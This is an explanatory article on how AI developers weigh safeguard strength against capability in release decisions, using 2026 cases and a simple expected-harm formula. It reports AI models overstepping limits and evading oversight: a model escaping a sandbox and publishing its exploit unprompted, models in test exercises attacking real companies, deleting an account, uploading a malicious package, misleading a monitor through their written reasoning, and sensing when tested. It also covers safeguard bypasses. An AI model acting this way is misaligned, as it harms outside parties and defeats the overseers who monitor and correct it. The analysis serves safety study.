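# Less safe or more dangerous: weighing safeguard failures against capabilities in AI release decisions

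## What a release decision decides

A release decision determines who may use a new artificial intelligence (AI) model and under what controls. The company that built the model normally makes the decision, after testing what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. This has become harder for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a model that can find flaws in a program for its owner to repair can also find them for someone who wants to break in. Two release decisions in the summer of 2026 had very different outcomes.

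On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever put on a model. Researchers at Amazon found a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. When the US government learned of the bypass, it put export controls on the model, and Anthropic shut Fable 5 off for everyone from 12 June until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

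The Beijing company Moonshot AI met no such obstacle in releasing Kimi K3. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model was well behind the leading models at carrying out cyberattacks, but that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting them. Four days later, Moonshot published the model for anyone to download.

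To judge which of the two was less safe and which was more dangerous, we first need to know what a developer gives up with each kind of release and what its safeguards consist of.

### The forms a release can take

The researcher Irene Solaiman described access to models as a gradient, rather than using the common labels "closed" and "open". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the gradient as running from fully closed systems through staged and hosted access to downloadable models and full openness, with each point trading some control for some openness. Four points on that gradient are enough to follow the disputes of 2026.

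A developer can keep a model for its own staff, running it on machines it controls. It can then log every use, and retrain the model or switch it off without asking anyone. Anthropic's employees used the model behind Fable 5 extensively in this way before launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with it. Any model a company keeps on its own machines could still be stolen. A thief would want the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic judged that a very capable state attacker who seriously tried might well get at the Fable 5 model's biological capabilities without any safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think such attackers were making this a priority.

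Under restricted access, a developer offers a model only to selected outsiders. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), pressure from the Trump administration led OpenAI to offer the model at first only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. A developer that restricts access knows each organisation it serves and can withdraw access from one without affecting the others. It often gives these users a model with fewer safeguards because it trusts them more.

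Most people use hosted AI models, which run on the provider's machines and receive requests through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that connects users' own software to the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the provider can still monitor use, update its safety filters, revoke access or shut the whole system down. Anthropic did most of this with Fable 5 in under three weeks. It suspended every user, trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored the model with that filter in place for everyone.

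Hosting has limits, however. A provider cannot recall an answer it has already given. It sees the request but not what the user does next, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that even providers who control access have only a narrow view of downstream use. A competitor can also send a hosted model huge numbers of requests and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic said it had already identified large-scale distillation attempts and warned that the resulting models could be released without appropriate safeguards.

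With open weights, the developer publishes the file itself. On the day Kimi K3's weights appeared, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that they take up 1.56 terabytes, and OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, was already offering K3 from seven providers. Moonshot can monitor and update the copy on its own servers, but its only control over other copies is a licence, which requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million in a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot has no practical way to enforce the licence against someone who runs a private copy and ignores the terms.

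The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats this loss of control as permanent. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer can no longer rely on detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses are found, controlling access, or withdrawing the model after an open release. The developer can publish a repaired version, but as Tse and colleagues point out, downstream users don't have to install it.

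Users have good reasons to want this permanence. Among the benefits of open weights, AISI lists a dependable base that no provider can alter or discontinue, and the ability to run models privately without sending data back to the provider. Fable 5's customers lost access to their model all at once on 12 June, whereas Moonshot could not cut off a company that runs K3 on its own machines.

Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but can never undo that release. K3 was a hosted model for eleven days before its developer published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes slower versions of this process, in which a developer first gives access to a small group of testers and watches for unexpected uses before a full open release.

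The developer chooses among these forms and also runs most of the tests that inform the choice. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, published a complaint that companies measure safety in private, against standards they set themselves. Government testers, chiefly AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine some models before or soon after release, but largely with the companies' consent. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get the two companies' new models to test. Regulators have mostly asked for disclosure. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require developers to document how they manage risk. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary review of new models,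 and the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for it before a launch. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, stresses that the order expressly disclaims any power to license models. Oversight has been firmer in practice than the order's text suggests. The export controls on Fable 5 and the vetted list for GPT-5.6 both came within the month, and the White House finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

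### Layers of safeguards

Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop people from misusing a model's capabilities. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several, an approach they call defence in depth. Zhang uses the common comparison to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a threat that gets through a hole in one slice meets the next.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so its effects remain in a downloaded model. But according to AISI, anyone who has the weights can often undo the training easily.

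A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that checks what the user asks and what the model answers, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Fable 5 launched with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for distillation, and for work on building rival frontier models. Deciding what to block is hard. A request to chain several software flaws into a working attack is plainly harmful, but a request to look for flaws in a program could come from the program's owner or from an attacker. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block both kinds of request, along with a wide range of others that are probably harmless. It told customers at launch to expect some of this over-blocking. The filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both justified and unjustified blocks.

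Account checks apply to the person rather than the text. A provider can verify identity, reserve some uses for vetted customers, and ban people who break the rules. These checks depend on what the provider knows about its customers. The June export controls, for example, required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Anthropic cut off everyone because, it said, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

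A provider can search its records for misuse that got past its safeguards. For Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. One reason it gives is that some attacks are spread across many requests, and a filter that checks one exchange at a time may miss them. This monitoring can't undo the harm from an answer someone has already used, but it can lead to a ban or a better filter.

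Safeguards can fail even when several are used together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in a November 2025 update that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure predates Fable 5's filters and describes the field in general, so it is a poor guide to how well any one model of 2026 would resist such attacks.

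### Bypasses, and what happens to a blocked request

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model that gets an answer its safeguards should have blocked. Bypasses vary widely in severity. A narrow bypass unlocks one specific behaviour, so an attacker who needs a different behaviour has to find another bypass. A universal bypass unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic also describes some bypasses as minor, meaning that they mostly get answers to requests the filters were blocking unnecessarily, and it classified the Amazon finding as minor. Because Anthropic was assessing its own product, that classification needs checking against the evidence.

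When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it knew of no universal bypass for the model but did not promise that none existed. Anthropic thinks that probably no one can make a model completely immune to bypasses, and that the realistic goal is to make serious ones so slow and costly that the company can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

When a request triggers one of Fable 5's filters, the user usually still gets an answer. Anthropic's apps automatically send the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user of the switch. The main API instead blocks the request and returns a coded reason, unless the customer has turned on the fallback.

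Anthropic justifies the arrangement partly on the grounds that an answer from Opus 4.8 is more useful than a refusal. The arrangement also makes over-blocking less harmful, because a programmer whose innocent question is blocked still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality. The security argument is that a weaker model can give an attacker less help. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is too strong as a general rule, because Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Still, on tests of skills such as writing working attacks, the model behind Fable 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 when its filters are off, and about the same when the filters are on and the fallback is working.

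### One model, released twice

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5. The two have identical weights, and the system card describes them as "two configurations" of one new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the filters on, and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The first partners were members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software. At launch, Anthropic was also planning a third arrangement, in which selected biology researchers would get the model with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on.

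Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same. The difference between them is the filters and who is allowed to work without them. Anthropic says that in the more than 95% of sessions where no filter fires, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. A customer migrating a large codebase or analysing a set of accounts would have little reason to notice which one was running.

Readers can therefore learn little from a test result without knowing which configuration produced it, and Anthropic notes this throughout the system card. Claims about the model also depend on the configuration. In its June post, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 provides no unique offensive capabilities, and also that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. Both statements can be true of the same weights because the one about Fable 5 assumes that its safeguards are working. Someone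 who got past all of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would in effect be using Mythos 5.

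## What "less safe" and "more dangerous" mean

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, barriers and risk, which everyday speech tends to merge. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a tank of chlorine at a waterworks. Barriers are whatever keeps the hazard from reaching people, such as the tank wall, the valves and the gas alarm. Risk combines the chance of harm despite the barriers with how bad that harm would be. A waterworks with a small tank and a corroded valve can pose less risk than one with an enormous tank and a sound valve, so an inspector who checked only the valves could rank the two wrongly.

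For an AI model, the hazard is its dangerous capability, meaning how much it could contribute to serious harm if nothing held it back. The barriers are its safeguards and its disposition, which is how it tends to act of its own accord. One model is less safe than another if its safeguards or disposition are less likely to prevent harm, and more dangerous if it can contribute more to harm once they fail. The EU's code of practice makes a similar distinction. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies that follow the code must consider both a model's capabilities and its propensities when they look for sources of risk.

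### Counting harmful events

A short formula shows how the two notions combine. Let N be the number of attempts that ill-intentioned people make to get harmful help from a model. Let b be the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and u the added chance of a harmful event when it does. The word "added" matters because some attackers would have succeeded with other tools. Then:

Expected harmful events = N × b × u

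"Expected" means the average over many repetitions, so 0.2 expected events a year is about one event every five years. Multiplying the expected number of events by H, the average harm per event, gives the expected harm. A less safe model has a higher b, while a more dangerous model has a higher u or H. Testers estimate b by attacking the safeguards and u by measuring how much the model helps people, and both estimates are rough.

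Suppose two models each face 1,000 attempts. Model A has terrible safeguards, so 90% of attempts succeed (b = 0.9), but it has little capability, so each success adds only a 0.01% chance of a harmful event (u = 0.0001). Model B's safeguards stop 99% of attempts (b = 0.01), but it is more capable, so each success adds a 2% chance (u = 0.02). The expected number of harmful events is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.09 for model A and 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2 for model B. Model A is far less safe, but model B produces more than twice as much expected harm, even if the events are equally bad.

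Suppose someone discovers a bypass that raises b by 0.01 on both models. Model A's total rises by 0.001 events, which hardly anyone would notice. Model B's rises by 0.2, which doubles it. A news story saying that one more attempt in a hundred now gets through would be accurate for both models, but the increase in events would be 200 times as large for Model B.

A more dangerous model can still carry less risk if its safeguards are good enough and stay that way. For example, if model B's developer reduced b to 0.001, the expected total would fall to 0.02 events, well below model A's.

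The formula is a simplification, and in practice its terms affect one another. N is unlikely to be the same for both models, because an attacker has little reason to spend a week defeating the safeguards of a model that can't help much. If model B attracted five times as many attempts, its expected total would be 1 event rather than 0.2. Providers only partly know N. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. These are only the cases Anthropic caught, so they give a minimum for the true number.

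Attempts are also not independent, because people share bypasses. Suppose there is a 99% chance that nobody finds a way past model B's safeguards, and a 1% chance that somebody finds a universal bypass and posts it online, so that all 1,000 attempts succeed. The average is still 0.2 events, but the actual result is either none or about 20, unless the provider blocks the bypass in time. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this difference, which matters because twenty attacks in one month may overwhelm defences that could have coped with the same number spread over a century.

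The people who are best at finding bypasses may also be best at using the answers. If the ten attempts that get past model B's safeguards all come from experts, for whom u is 0.1 instead of 0.02, the expected total is 1 event. Multiplying an average b by an average u would then understate the risk by a factor of five.

### Safety margin and over-blocking

Engineers usually build things to be stronger than they need to be. The safety margin is how far protection exceeds the minimum needed to keep risk acceptable, so measuring it requires first deciding how much risk is acceptable. According to AI Frontiers, the EU's code requires companies to make that decision in advance and keep risk below the level they chose.

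Suppose the limit for each of our two models is 0.25 expected events. Model A has much worse safeguards than Model B but a wider safety margin. It would stay under the limit with no safeguards, since its total at b = 1 is 0.1. Model B stays under the limit only if b is at most 0.0125, and its actual b is 0.01. It would exceed the limit if three more attempts per thousand got through.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* uses "safety margin" differently, to mean a band of requests that the filter blocks as a precaution even though they are very likely harmless. This over-blocking can widen the margin in the engineering sense if the band also includes some harmful requests that a narrower filter would have missed. Anthropic reported this kind of trade-off in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, one of its less capable models. On tests of cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's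 coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version, but it also refused more requests that it should have answered.

But a filter can block thousands of innocent questions about viruses and still miss a dangerous one that is disguised in an unusual way, in which case the over-blocking has achieved nothing. Confusing the two senses leads to mistakes. When Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter so that far fewer harmless requests would trigger it, a reader with the engineering sense in mind might have concluded that the model had become less safe, but that would follow only if more harmful requests now got through.

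### Four combinations

Combining the b and u values of the two invented models gives four cases. The table shows the expected number of harmful events from 1,000 attempts in each.

| | Weak safeguards (b = 0.9) | Strong safeguards (b = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability (u = 0.0001) | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| High capability (u = 0.02) | 18 | 0.2 |

A model with low capability and weak safeguards will do badly on any test that counts refusals, but it will cause little harm. Giving it strong safeguards would prevent 0.089 events. That may still be worth doing if it takes little effort, but over-blocking burdens legitimate users, and the safeguards would prevent little harm to offset that burden.

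For a highly capable model, the same improvement in safeguards prevents 17.8 events. Fable 5 has high capability and strong safeguards, so its safety depends almost entirely on keeping b low. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic relies on restricted access to keep N low instead. The worst case is a highly capable model with weak safeguards and unrestricted access.

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025, is an example of weak safeguards with limited capability. A couple of weeks later, Schneider (2025) interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Anthropic had been testing whether models would give out information about biological weapons that people could not find on Google or easily find in textbooks. Amodei said that DeepSeek's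 model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He added that he did not think the models of the day were "literally dangerous" in this way, though they might be later that year or the next.

In the formula's terms, Amodei reported a b close to 1 and a u he considered still too small to matter. He gave no scores, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek's that was lobbying for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so his harsh verdict on the safeguards deserves some caution. His concession that the model was not yet dangerous is more credible, because it weakened his own case. The test he described separates safeguards from capability less clearly than his summary suggests, because a model that supplies facts missing from textbooks has some capability as well as poor safeguards. He also did not explain how far the answers fell short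 of being dangerous.

Amodei applied the same reasoning to open weights. He said that a model's power mattered most, and that if a model was not very powerful, neither its theft nor its release was a concern. So a developer can release several models with poor safeguards without serious consequences and then, without changing its practices, release one for which safeguards matter a great deal. He advised DeepSeek to start taking the problem seriously before that happened.

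### The mountaineering guide

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Companies now use models as agents, which run programs, edit files and work through long tasks with little supervision. Researchers call a model aligned to the extent that it acts as its developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed this risk for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected customers that April. To cause harm, the model must attempt a harmful action and succeed, so Anthropic estimated the two chances separately.

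The formula needs only small changes. N becomes the number of occasions when the model could do harm, and b becomes the chance that it tries to and no control stops it. u and H still describe what happens after that. A model is less safe if it behaves badly, and more dangerous if it has great abilities and wide access, even if it behaves well.

Anthropic put both halves of this into the system card for Mythos Preview. It called the model the best-aligned it had ever released, by a significant margin, and said that the same model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. To reconcile the two, it compared the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and follow that guide to more remote places. The argument has four premises:

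1. A more able model does more damage when it misbehaves, and users find its methods harder to follow.
2. People trust a more able model more, so they check less of its work.
3. They also give it more autonomy, in the form of longer tasks and wider access.
4. Together these changes outweigh the improvement in its behaviour.

Anthropic's experience supports the claim about ability. During one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a sealed test computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so using a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites. A less able model with the same tendency to publicize its success would have had no exploit to post. In another case, a researcher asked an early version to stop one test job, and it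 shut down every other user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful.

Anthropic's evidence on trust and autonomy comes from its own use of the model. Because the model seemed reliable, employees used it more broadly than earlier models, often with greater access and less human interaction. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first used them. It had introduced a 24-hour testing period before internal use, but the testing did not catch the worst behaviour.

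But people choose how much to trust a model. A climbing company can forbid its best guide from taking clients up the most dangerous face, and an employer can keep reviewing an excellent model's work. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reduces the argument to the point that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. This leaves out trust and autonomy, the factors a developer can most easily change.

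Whether the risk rises depends on the size of each change. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, works unsupervised on three times as many tasks, and does twice as much damage per failure. Expected harm triples (0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3). If it misbehaved a tenth as often, expected harm would fall by 40%. Anthropic published no such calculation. Overall, it judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

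The claim that the model was the best-aligned so far also has weak points. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found signs in about 29% of its main behavioural tests that Mythos Preview was considering, without saying so, whether it was being tested. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. When outside testers started it partway through an act of sabotage against its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. Neither result shows that the model behaved worse overall, but both make its good average less reassuring.

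### When Claude models entered real systems

Incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 tested the argument more harshly. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic searched its own records and nine days later published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models were running without Anthropic's cybersecurity filters, as is normal when testers want to measure raw ability.

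In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its practice target, then found a real company with a nearly identical name. Over four runs, it attacked the real company, took several hundred rows of data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account and took more than a thousand actions trying to find one, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually registered with a disposable address. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

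An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It searched the open internet for the target and broke into another organisation's systems, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for giving up did not work, and it then broke into a stranger's machine.

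In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. It withdrew that explanation in September after a longer investigation. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the internet was real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

The evidence for bias in Mythos 5 is quite strong. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. The investigators also replayed the moment when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. It said the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but went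 ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

These incidents only partly fit the mountaineering argument. The models didn't need great hacking skill. In its July report, Anthropic said that they had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and that the most serious impact came from Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models it described. But Mythos 5's persistence was a kind of ability, and so, in effect, was its skill at justifying itself. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half of them.

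Autonomy clearly made things worse. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and nobody stepped in. Two of the organisations attacked had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. But the models had this freedom because everyone believed that the test environment was sealed, not because they had earned it through good behaviour, as the seasoned guide does. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether people trust models more as they become more capable.

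Anthropic's claim that behaviour was improving while capability alone raised the risk was about Mythos Preview, and it does not extend to Mythos 5. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that it behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. In the terms used here, Mythos 5 was more dangerous and, in this situation, also less safe, which the tests before release had missed.

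Anthropic traced part of the problem to its own training choices. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. Employees found the second much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

Later models show that behaviour and capability can change independently. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, yet it took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs of the same exercise. In a related test, Mythos 5 tried to get out of a sealed environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of harmful action in the first exercise, at 12%, although Anthropic had rated its general alignment below that of the company's more capable recent models. A model's average behaviour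 is evidently a weak guide to how it will behave when stuck on an impossible task.

These percentages do not predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary work. An automated tester was trying to provoke them, and in every harmful run the model correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although it agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation. The large gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is probably real, but small differences between the other models mean little.

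A configuration error cannot explain every incident, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. The model was again running without its cybersecurity safeguards, but this time the testers had connected it to the internet on purpose.

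### The objection that models are neither safe nor unsafe

Some critics think it is a mistake to call a model "less safe" at all. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety make no sense until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. They give the example of a phishing email, which is an ordinary email with a link. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model writing the email has no access to. Developers could make a model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Likewise, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs answered are general questions about biology.

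In "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites do more against phishing than refusal training can. They make an exception for content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children, and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to deliberate misuse.

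Snover gives a more recent version in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, imagining a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The system is safe however intelligent its model is, because the engineer has left the model no way to do anything else.

Much of this is right and fits the formula. For phishing emails, b is close to 1 for any model that can write a decent letter, so reducing phishing requires reducing u, as email scanners do. More generally, no model has a single b or u, because both depend on who is attacking, what software surrounds the model and what defences the victims have.

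Comparisons between models can still be meaningful. A car's stopping distance depends on the road and the weather, but on the same wet road one car stops sooner than another. "Less safe" and "more dangerous" compare models in the same way, with the attackers and defences held fixed. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) made a practical version of this point in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also combines model and context. It applies to companies that provide models rather than complete AI systems, but commits them to a principle of "contextual risk assessment and mitigation".

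Snover's example works because one engineer controls the whole system. But a company deciding whether to release a general-purpose model doesn't yet know most of the settings in which people will use it, and if the company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the restrictions around them. The company can only judge the model across the uses it can foresee.

Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to find out what new models make possible for attackers, such as automating a complex cyberattack, so that defenders get early warning. That amounts to asking whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, so their objection applies mostly to the word "safe".

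The incidents of 2026 had causes both in the models and in their surroundings. The configuration error was in the surroundings. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters are also separate from the model, and Anthropic found that they would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But the models themselves also made a difference. When Anthropic put Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 through the same simulated exercise, with the same instructions and no filters, one did something severely harmful more than twice as often as the other.

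## Measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold

When a model gives testers no useful help with a chemical weapon, it may have refused, or it may lack the necessary chemistry knowledge. The difference matters because bypassing a refusal yields useful help only if the model has that knowledge. Both cases produce the same low score, so testers need to measure the model's capability without safeguards and test the safeguards separately.

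FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, wants developers to publish test results for their models both with and without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the leading developers' disclosures and found that developers rarely tested a model both ways. FAR.AI's summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, gives examples from early 2025. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1, Anthropic only capability results for Claude 3.5, Google only results with safeguards on for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek no safety evaluation of R1.

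FAR.AI also tried the idea on four models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured the models' knowledge with exam questions about hazardous chemistry that were too harmless to trigger a refusal. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
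|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | under 15% |

All four models are long out of date, but the results still show why both tests are needed. The knowledge test doesn't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and the compliance test doesn't distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Together, the tests identify GPT-4o as the model to worry about and show that bypassing o1's safeguards would give an attacker more than bypassing Gemini's. FAR.AI set the cut-offs at 60% knowledge and 20% compliance, and admits that both are arbitrary.

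*Mind the Mitigation Gap* also argues that a model may seem safe only because it is weak. If its developer never tests the safeguards, nobody knows whether they would be good enough for the next, stronger model.

### Getting the most out of a model

The simplest way to separate a model's ability from its refusals is for the developer to give testers a version with its filters off, or a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Testers without such a version have to work around the refusals, which can be easy. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past those refusals with very little effort.

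A low score may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or poor tools, even when the model refuses nothing. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. It includes setting the model's budget of tokens, the fragments of words it reads and writes. With a larger budget, a model can reason for longer, try more approaches and recover from more mistakes.

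*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the token budget matters. The researchers, all at AISI, ran up to 12 leading models on seven sets of hard tasks, with ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens. When a model ran short of working memory, it could replace its earlier steps with a summary. It could also submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs the testers told it whether each answer was right. A hacker often gets the same feedback by seeing whether an attack works.

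Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including hacking and mathematics. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test that keeps the same small budget will therefore increasingly understate what new models can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets. The top of the range indicates what a well-funded group could get from a model, and the bottom what someone with little money could get. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, so even their highest scores are a lower bound on the models' abilities.

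### Measuring uplift with people

A test score shows what the model can do, but the u in the formula for expected harm depends on what a person can do with the model's help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes this as the distance that still separates a particular person or group from a particular harm. A state laboratory may already have the staff, equipment and materials for a biological weapon and lack only one piece of expertise. If a model supplies that piece, the laboratory may be able to finish the weapon, while a novice with the same answer would still lack nearly everything else.

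Uplift studies directly measure how much access to a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group with access to the model or a group with only the baseline tools, then compare how well the two groups do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

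Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models made no clear difference to completion. Participants with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though that difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

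Only nine people finished, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. Its result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would be without them, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with wide uncertainty. The models tested were also a year older than Fable 5, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

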